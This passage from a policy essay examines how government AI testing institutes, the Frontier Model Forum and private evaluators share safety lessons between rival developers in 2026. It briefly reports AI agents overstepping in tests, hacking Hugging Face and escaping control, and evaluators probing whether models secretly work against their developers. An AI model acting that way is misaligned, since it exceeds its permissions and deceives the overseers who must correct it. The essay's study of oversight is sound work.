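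| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The restrictions are public; the centre's part in them is not |
| September | UK AISI says it has no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Letter from its director |
| 24 September | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI | Unnamed American officials and one unnamed British official |
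| 11–12 October | News breaks that Washington has dropped the request; Britain says its tests continue | Press report for the first; a minister for the second |
| 12 October and 8 November | Reports that the centre's staff will answer, or already answer, to the White House | Unnamed current and former officials |
| 19–23 November | The national cyber director leaves, and the intelligence chief takes over his office for now | White House officials |

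### A director for four days

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April. The White House removed him four days into the job, and Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

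A competitor such as OpenAI might reasonably have worried about Burns too, because it would have been handing prototypes to an office run by someone who had worked for its closest rival. But few people have the skills for this work, and most of them learned them at a developer. Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. An institute can manage such ties by keeping staff out of decisions about their former employers. If the White House removed Burns because of where he had worked, though, Anthropic had grounds to fear that its own dealings with the centre would suffer for the same reason.

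The centre has not had a settled leader since. Chris Fall was running it by June. AP reports that Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, that the head of NIST has also served as acting director, and that other staff have left. Even if nobody intends any bias, these departures matter to a hub because testers take unwritten lessons with them.

### The June order and the missing reports

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the limit at 90 days. The stated aim was to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

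The order gave the technical work to other agencies. According to Senator Budd's office, the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA must develop a classified way to measure models' hacking ability. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials thought the order had given a new group the work that the centre was already doing.

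Under the order, the NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. That may only mean that Alder can see its own results. If the provision also covers Birch, the director can tell a developer what the government found in a rival's model, which none of the public testing agreements clearly allows. But the director runs an intelligence agency and may have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Birch would also need staff with security clearance to read a classified assessment.

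A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, the centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

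The centre seems to have stopped publishing its series of detailed evaluations under its own name, but it published the assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July and the incident practices with the NSA and CISA in October. By November AP was describing the centre as having stopped publishing its research, which is a little too strong.

Rival American developers probably lost less from the pause than the headlines implied, since most of those evaluations covered Chinese models. Losing studies like the January 2025 one on hijacking would be more serious, and the pause seems to cover them. That study drew a lesson from a named Anthropic model and came with a test anyone could run.

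### Export controls on a company that had joined

Anthropic first offered Mythos only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security flaws. In the second week of June it released a public version with more safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls blocked the release of the models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) report in *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* that the controls effectively removed the models from the internet.

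The department that imposed the controls also houses the centre, and Anthropic had been giving the centre access to its models for almost two years. Any developer in the same position would want to know whether the centre's test results had prompted the controls.

Transformer's account suggests that they had little to do with it. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it only days before it went offline. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle between people with influence over the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. On this account, the centre had just as small a role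 when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

An outsider can't rule out that the tests mattered more than Transformer's article suggests, because an official who has heard a briefing about a model's hacking skills may act on it without citing it. The article also argues for a stronger centre, and a story in which politicians ignore the experts suits that argument.

If the account is right, Anthropic would have faced the same controls without a testing agreement, so cooperating did it no harm. That should reassure the other members, although they have to rely on a reporter's reconstruction. NASA can promise pilots that it removes their names from reports before the regulator sees them. The commerce secretary could promise developers that test findings won't be used in export decisions, but NIST's announcements include no such promise.

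### Washington first, London second

In September Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model that had overstepped in its July tests. Anthropic had said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

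On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office, the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

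The American official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI had tested Mythos, Fable 5 and Astra before their launches. That seems to contradict him, unless American testers had gone first each time, since the request set an order of testing and did not ban British tests outright.

But the order matters when a test has to finish before a launch. Suppose a developer opens a model to testers 30 days before release and the Americans take three weeks. The British then have nine days to attack it, report what they find and check the repairs. UK AISI had already run out of time on Astra. The latest models were on sale before Politico's story appeared. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. UK AISI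 could test those as any customer could, but any flaw it found would already be in a model people were using.

Mythos 5.1 differed because UK AISI could not even buy access to it. Mint reported that Anthropic appeared to be following the White House's request, while Bloomberg had reported earlier that the company gave no explanation. Anthropic may also have kept the model in the United States for its own security reasons or to avoid another round of export controls. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in late July but had no access to Mythos 5.1 in September, so it could not check, or tell anyone else, whether the new model still overstepped.

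Developers also stood to lose from the request, because UK AISI seems to give them more feedback than the US centre does. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. The centre may have found some that the companies left out for security reasons, but the White House was putting the tester with fewer published findings first.

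### The request reversed

On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) relays the Telegraph's report that he had lobbied for the change.

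Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Stronger evidence came on 1 December, when UK AISI published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. They were the first to solve Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to solve it. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the tests ran without the usual safeguards against helping attackers, which suggests that OpenAI was still giving the institute special access. It isn't clear whether UK AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch.

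There is less evidence about Anthropic. Narayan didn't list all the models under test or confirm in October that Mythos 5.1 had arrived. UK AISI said in December that it planned to try Zero Energy on other companies' models. A result for a new Anthropic model would answer part of the question.

Asked whether access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain can credibly claim to be neutral between American developers because it has no large national champion to protect, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Prime minister Burnham made a similar case in New York the week the story broke, presenting Britain as an honest broker between nations. But the institute can treat OpenAI and Anthropic fairly and still lose access to both if the US government asks them to stop cooperating.

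### Who the American testers answer to

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' summary of the story, they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

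AP reported on 8 November, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The two accounts come from different unnamed people and are broadly consistent, so some such arrangement probably exists. Its extent is less certain, since "informally" suggests that the staff still formally belong to the Commerce Department. The White House didn't answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

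If the reports are right, Cairncross was involved in almost every event of the year. He helped manage the office that tested rival companies' models, helped decide to keep the results from the public, and ran the office that asked for the British tests to be delayed. He also carried out the June order and held technical meetings with Anthropic after the export controls. AP quoted critics who feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. A developer might instead fear that officials would slant the findings against it or treat a favoured rival more gently. All three are easier when a few people control testing, publication and access.

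Cairncross left in November. Isenstadt and Curi's sources described his departure as amicable and said he wanted to give the Senate time to confirm a successor before Democrats took control in January. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that a Wall Street Journal source said Trump had supported firing him for lacking the right credentials. He had clashed at times with technology executives and colleagues over how closely to oversee the leading models.

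Cairncross's temporary replacement is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who already coordinates the government's AI policy. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that Clayton would hold the post until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. It isn't public whether he will also take over Cairncross's part in running the centre. If he does, the country's top intelligence official will oversee tests that developers joined when a standards agency ran them.

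Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force. Its members include the Pentagon's technology chief and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The commission can sue companies over unfair competition and deceptive claims. There is no evidence that the centre's findings reach the commission through the force, but a developer's lawyers would probably ask whether they do.

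Officials also leave government for AI developers. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left the government in June and joined OpenAI in October. There is no sign that he took any developer's test results with him, and he may never have seen any. But Arrow's point that knowledge leaves with employees also applies to officials, and Anthropic can't check what a former official remembers when he joins OpenAI.

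British oversight has also had problems, though milder ones. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date during the parliamentary recess.

### What the developers did

No developer is known to have left either institute in 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US centre on 5 May, weeks after Burns's removal. This is some evidence that his removal didn't deter them, though they had probably begun negotiating before it. All five agreements NIST has announced predate the publication pause and the export controls, so they can't show how either affects companies' willingness to sign.

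The clearest case of reduced access is Mythos 5.1, where the pressure came from a government. Reduced access for the US centre would be harder to see. The main part of OpenAI's report on Astra does not include the centre's tests. OpenAI may have given the centre less access, but it is at least as likely that the centre did its tests and officials wanted the results kept quiet.

OpenAI, by contrast, publicly called for a stronger US centre in the first week of June. According to AP, it asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The call came after Burns's removal but before the publication pause became news, so it wasn't a protest against the pause. It suggests that OpenAI did not expect the centre to harm the company. OpenAI may also have hoped that a strong federal tester would head off stricter laws, or that demanding tests would burden smaller competitors more.

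Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have objected publicly to the request about British tests. Their silence is weak evidence of what they thought, because criticising the White House is risky for a company that depends on its export decisions, as Anthropic had learned in June.

The open complaints came from both parties in Congress. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, the two officials who, according to the later report, were already helping to run the centre. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. He asked only that the centre keep working alongside the other agencies and be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative, sent the commerce secretary the letter that also asked about the missing agreements page. AP says Congress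 began asking that month why the reports had stopped.

### Has the US centre stopped being neutral?

Critics think the government is taking control of a technical office. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that officials should explain decisions about model safety openly because they have such large public consequences. In the critics' view, the centre lost its independence in stages, as the White House chose who could lead it, what it could publish and whom it answered to. The September request then showed that the same officials could also interrupt the link with Britain.

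The administration's side has good arguments. Detailed accounts of how a model attacks computer systems can help attackers, and classified tests are harder for developers to train on. The September request gave American agencies time to repair their systems before more people had access to a dangerous tool, much as security researchers give a software company time to fix a flaw before announcing it. Some people told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer's account of June gives this some support, because the centre had the right expertise but was not in the room where the decision was made.

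Secrecy could even help a hub attract members. A developer with weak safeguards has less to fear from a tester that doesn't publish, and Birch has a reason to join because it can no longer read Alder's lesson without joining. But this depends on the centre passing lessons to its members in private. If it neither publishes nor warns, the lessons stay with the government, and Birch learns nothing whether it joins or not. There is no public sign that the centre began sending such warnings when it stopped publishing. Private warnings would be hard to see, but OpenAI or another supporter of the centre could easily have mentioned receiving them.

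The extra money hasn't arrived either. The centre's regular budget was still $10 million in November. According to Transformer, a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million.

On present evidence, the critics are right that the US centre is less independent of the White House than it was in 2025. They have less evidence that it treats developers unequally. Anthropic suffered most, through the supply-chain label, Burns's removal and the export controls, but the centre apparently had little to do with the export controls, and the administration also held up an OpenAI model. Nobody has reported that the centre leaked a company's secrets or softened a favoured company's results. The British link survived, but it is now clear that one White House office can suspend it.

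### Why staying in proves little

It would be easy to conclude from the lack of departures that developers still trust the institutes. The theory gives a reason for caution. In the worked example, joining pays only if the feedback, f, is worth more than the expected cost of a leak, pc. The risk of government action counts too, but only as far as joining changes it. If the government would act with probability q₁ against a member and q₀ against a non-member, and its action costs the company d, then joining pays when

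f > pc + (q₁ − q₀)d.

The table uses invented numbers, with a leak cost pc of 0.5 and a loss d of 10. It leaves out lessons from other developers, on the assumption that members and outsiders get the same ones.

| Value of feedback | Chance of action if the company joins | Chance if it stays out | Net gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
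| 0 | 10% | 20% | 0 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5 |

In the first row, the government is equally likely to act against members and non-members, which fits Transformer's account of the June controls. The company joins because it values the feedback. In the second row, test results prompt the government to act, and the company leaves. In the third row, the company gets nothing useful from the testers but stays because officials would be more suspicious of a company that refused. An observer who sees only that a company has stayed cannot tell the first row from the third.

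The third row is plausible for Anthropic. It had already lost its products to export controls for a time, so it would be reluctant to annoy the Commerce Department by ending its testing agreement. The third row is plausible for the others too, because leaving in the autumn, after a summer of escaped agents, would have made them look as if they had something to hide. Companies also sell to governments and would not want to upset a customer.

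A developer that no longer trusts the centre could also stay and give it only shallow access. Outsiders wouldn't know, because the agreements are secret and the list of members would stay the same. The centre would lose the lessons most worth passing on, which come from deep access like that of 2025.

Better evidence would come from choices that a company could make either way with little consequence. Anthropic made such a choice in 2025 when it disclosed a list of known weaknesses, and a similar disclosure to the US centre in 2027 would suggest that trust had survived. A first agreement with Meta would also be evidence, as would an account of the centre's tests as detailed as the ones both companies published in September 2025.

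The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress that would double the centre's budget, would also write its role into law, making it harder for officials to sideline. The bill calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, State or War (as the administration now calls the Pentagon), partly because the Commerce Department's duty to promote business can conflict with safety. Any of these moves would remove that conflict but might create another problem for the centre's neutrality. Anthropic, for example, would be unlikely to find it easier to share its secrets with the Department of War, because its quarrel with the government began over military use of its models.

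## Other channels for the same lessons

A developer that no longer trusts the US centre can still learn from its rivals in other ways. Six large companies exchange warnings through an industry body, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and private evaluators work for several developers. The more lessons pass through these channels, the less the institutes matter as a hub, even if they are useful as testers.

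### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies launched in July 2023 and support financially. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 every member signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in hacking or making biological weapons. Alder's six-message trick would clearly be covered. Alder could give Birch the whole attack, whereas an institute could probably only hint at it.

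The agreement also limits what Birch may do with the attack. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, all of them for safety or security. Birch could use the attack to test its own filter or to train its model to refuse such requests, but not to study Alder's product for commercial reasons. In the worked example, this lowers c, the loss from sharing, but doesn't eliminate it, because Alder can't see how Birch's engineers use what they have read.

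Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum alerted researchers at member companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's reports on misuse, all of which were already public. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had also shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The May brief added that this sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

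The Forum has made the clearest public claim that safety lessons pass privately between rival developers, and neither institute has made a similar one. But the Forum gives no counts and describes no specific warning or fix, and the companies it praises fund it.

*Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a blog post that relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026, describes the most specific case, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. The Forum's director told Congress in June that distillation transfers the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). It also costs the American companies business, so they would have had a reason to cooperate even if they didn't care about safety.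 Rivals probably share most readily when the harm comes from outside the group.

The Forum and the institutes reach different developers. Meta belongs to the Forum but isn't a known partner of either institute, while xAI has an agreement with the US centre but isn't a Forum member. Cedar has no Forum membership or institute agreement, so the Forum leaves it out just as a members-only institute would. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other leading developers, and in May it was still working on doing so.

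### The nuclear classifier

In 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It developed the classifier with American national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and was already using it on conversations with Claude. The company promised to share its approach with the Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA.

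The Forum's 2026 publications don't show whether Anthropic kept this promise. They mention neither the classifier nor any nuclear project, and the shared resources they describe cover biology and hacking. But they also don't say which companies contributed those resources, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic shared nothing.

Even if it did, Birch would still need the NNSA. Anthropic explained that a private company has trouble assessing nuclear risks alone because the information is so sensitive. Birch could learn from the Forum how Anthropic organised the project, but it would need government experts to tell it which questions are dangerous, and they would bring what they had learned from building Anthropic's classifier. For this one risk, the NNSA is better placed than either institute to pass lessons between developers.

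### Rivals that test each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that companies should compare notes because no single team can explore every useful idea for a test. Each company got tests its own staff hadn't designed and a competitor's opinion of its models, without needing a third party.

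The companies tested only models that were already on sale. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers this a shortcoming, since a developer would rather hear about a flaw before its customers can run into it. He also explains why competition law may discourage companies from going further. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

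| What developers might agree to do | Felstead's view of the legal risk |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models, share incident reports or build a model for safety tests | Probably low, since courts would be likely to apply the rule of reason |
| Exchange technical information that reveals release dates or pricing plans | Higher, because it could help them coordinate |
| Pause development when a rival's model fails a safety test | Considerable, since a court could treat the pause as a limit on output |
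| Set a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research | Very high, whatever the motive |

The low-risk row includes most of what a safety hub would do. Felstead is concerned that uncertainty deters companies anyway. Competitors and customers can sue, as can the government, and a company that loses may have to pay three times the damage it caused. In December 2024, the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

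Felstead suggests several remedies. Developers could register joint research under a 1993 law that guarantees courts will judge it under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, though this wouldn't cover an agreement to pause. They could ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a plan before acting on it. Congress could exempt the sharing of information about serious AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.

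In June 2026 Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give the government voluntarily. His members would benefit from the guidance, but their agreement shows that current law doesn't stop them from sharing narrowly defined safety information.

### Would a government hub reduce the legal risk?

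It would help in two ways. First, Section 1 applies only to agreements, and Alder and Birch would each have a separate contract with the institute. If the institute's staff alone decide whether to warn Birch, the two companies haven't agreed on anything. Second, the staff can remove release dates, prices and product plans before they pass on a lesson.

But separate contracts don't always protect the companies. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Apple had organised price-fixing among e-book publishers, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. Official approval isn't a reliable defence either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would not be immune even if officials knew of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

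Felstead discusses a proposal that comes closer to a safety hub. Every developer would use the same auditor and promise to pause certain work whenever the auditor reported that any developer's model had failed a test. Felstead thinks the auditor's independence could help persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but the promise might still count as a limit on output. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

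A government hub would therefore help developers who wanted to act together after a warning, but only if the government had the power to order the action. It would have little advantage in passing on the warning itself. When Birch hears that filters should read whole conversations, it decides alone whether to change its filters, and the Forum already passes on such warnings under rules that it says comply with antitrust law.

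### Private evaluators

Several private organisations test models for more than one developer. OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs alongside the two government institutes in a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

Their independence has limits. In 2025 METR reviewed OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal safety advisers. But under its nondisclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

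METR had more freedom after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack and published their findings in August. This made the findings available to every rival at once, about two months before the US centre and its partner agencies issued their practices for such incidents. The investigators had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'.

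In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The table combines accounts from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

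| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether the safeguards would notice | Code, training data and intermediate versions of models, for agreed models, periods and questions | Two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and test the systems that monitor for it | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI expects reports from the programme |
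| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough, and in 2027 how they affect release decisions | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | OpenAI expects reports from the programme |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and correct training | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

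Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI approved, although it can ask for others, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. The company replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, which it expects to deepen. Mother Jones was among the harshest critics, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

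*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. By comparison, Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months.

Apollo's publication terms would affect how much Birch could learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to omit a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential.

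Suppose Apollo finds that part of OpenAI's training rewards models for hiding what they do. Birch would learn that this can happen and roughly how much evidence Apollo had. If OpenAI removed the details of the training, Birch would have to work out for itself whether its own training has the same fault.

According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI generally compensates outside evaluators with money or subsidised computing, regardless of what they find. If the November agreements follow that policy, the compensation doesn't depend on good results, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to please the company, as an auditor does. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its current role looks much like contract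 work.

### Can an evaluator carry a lesson to the next client?

An evaluator who spends four months looking for hidden misbehaviour at OpenAI would, like the institutes' testers, know where to look first at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. If the cooling-off periods apply to work for competitors, they protect OpenAI's secrets but also delay the spread of safety lessons.

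Transluce's published *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for warning developers privately about serious security flaws, including universal jailbreaks, before publication if the delay is likely to reduce harm. Transluce remains free to publish. This arrangement resembles the compromise of warning Alder first and telling everyone later. The institutes' public agreements contain nothing so specific. Transluce's policy doesn't create a private channel to competitors, so Birch would normally have to wait for publication.

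A shared evaluator can also spread its own mistakes. ITPro has named Irregular, the testing firm formerly called Pattern Labs, as the source of the "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular was unusually well placed to compare what had gone wrong at each company and warn the others, but it was also the reason the three rivals had similar problems.

### The channels compared

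The entry for direct tests in the table's last column differs from the others because OpenAI and Anthropic also published their findings.

| Channel | Access | Secrecy | Independence from developers | Independence from government | Documented onward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Deep at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, but too little time with Astra in 2026 | Confidentiality law, and probably private contracts | High, although developers can refuse access | Low, and American officials can interrupt its access | Weak: it tested Astra using lessons from other companies' incidents, which may have been public |
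| US centre | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | Criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets, and unpublished agreements | High, although developers can refuse access | Low, since the White House influences its leadership and publications | Weak: it used a biology test on o1 after piloting it on Claude |
| Frontier Model Forum | Whatever members choose to share | Members only, with limits on use | Low, because members fund it | High | Claimed by the Forum, without cases or counts |
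| Direct tests | Each other's released models | Neither company has to reveal its design | None | High, within competition law | One clear case, in 2025 |
| Private evaluators | Code, training data and unreleased models, in agreed areas | Nondisclosure agreements, and developers may ask for cuts | Partial, since developers set the terms and may pay | High | No clear case, but their public reports reach every rival |

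### Could private evaluators replace the institutes?

One argument for private evaluators is that they can see more than the institutes. The institutes have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models from outside, while Apollo and METR can examine how OpenAI trained a model and how it behaved when employees used it. Private firms were also doing some of the institutes' usual work by September, when they searched Astra for jailbreaks.

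They also have no power over a developer and don't report to a commerce secretary, so working with them should add less to the risk of government action. Some risk remains, because officials can read public reports. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which, the state said, the company had lost control of its models. A developer facing such a lawsuit might ask for more cuts to the next report.

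Critics reply that the evaluators depend on the companies and lack classified expertise. The institutes also depend on the companies for access, but they are funded by taxpayers and don't need another contract. Apollo Research itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the new assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight.

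The argument about government expertise is strongest for nuclear weapons, as Anthropic's work with the NNSA shows, and probably holds for some biological and hacking risks. It is much weaker for the risk that models deceive their developers or escape from tests. METR and Apollo specialise in those problems, and the evidence they need is inside the companies, not in secret government files. It would make sense for the institutes to handle the first group of risks and for private evaluators to handle much of the second.

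The institutes and the Forum could also work together without any formal link. Suppose UK AISI finds the six-message trick and tells Alder. Once Alder has fixed its filter, it can share the attack with the other Forum members. Birch gets the full details with Alder's consent, so the secrecy laws that restrict the institute don't prevent this. Alder would have learned of the attack only because of the testers, who could not have shared as much of it themselves.

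This may already have happened. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have received the most detailed feedback from the institutes, both belong to the Forum, and its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. But the Forum doesn't say where those jailbreaks came from. Alder could also keep the lesson to itself, and xAI and Cedar would miss it either way. An institute could make sharing more likely by asking, when it checks a repair, whether the developer has warned the others.
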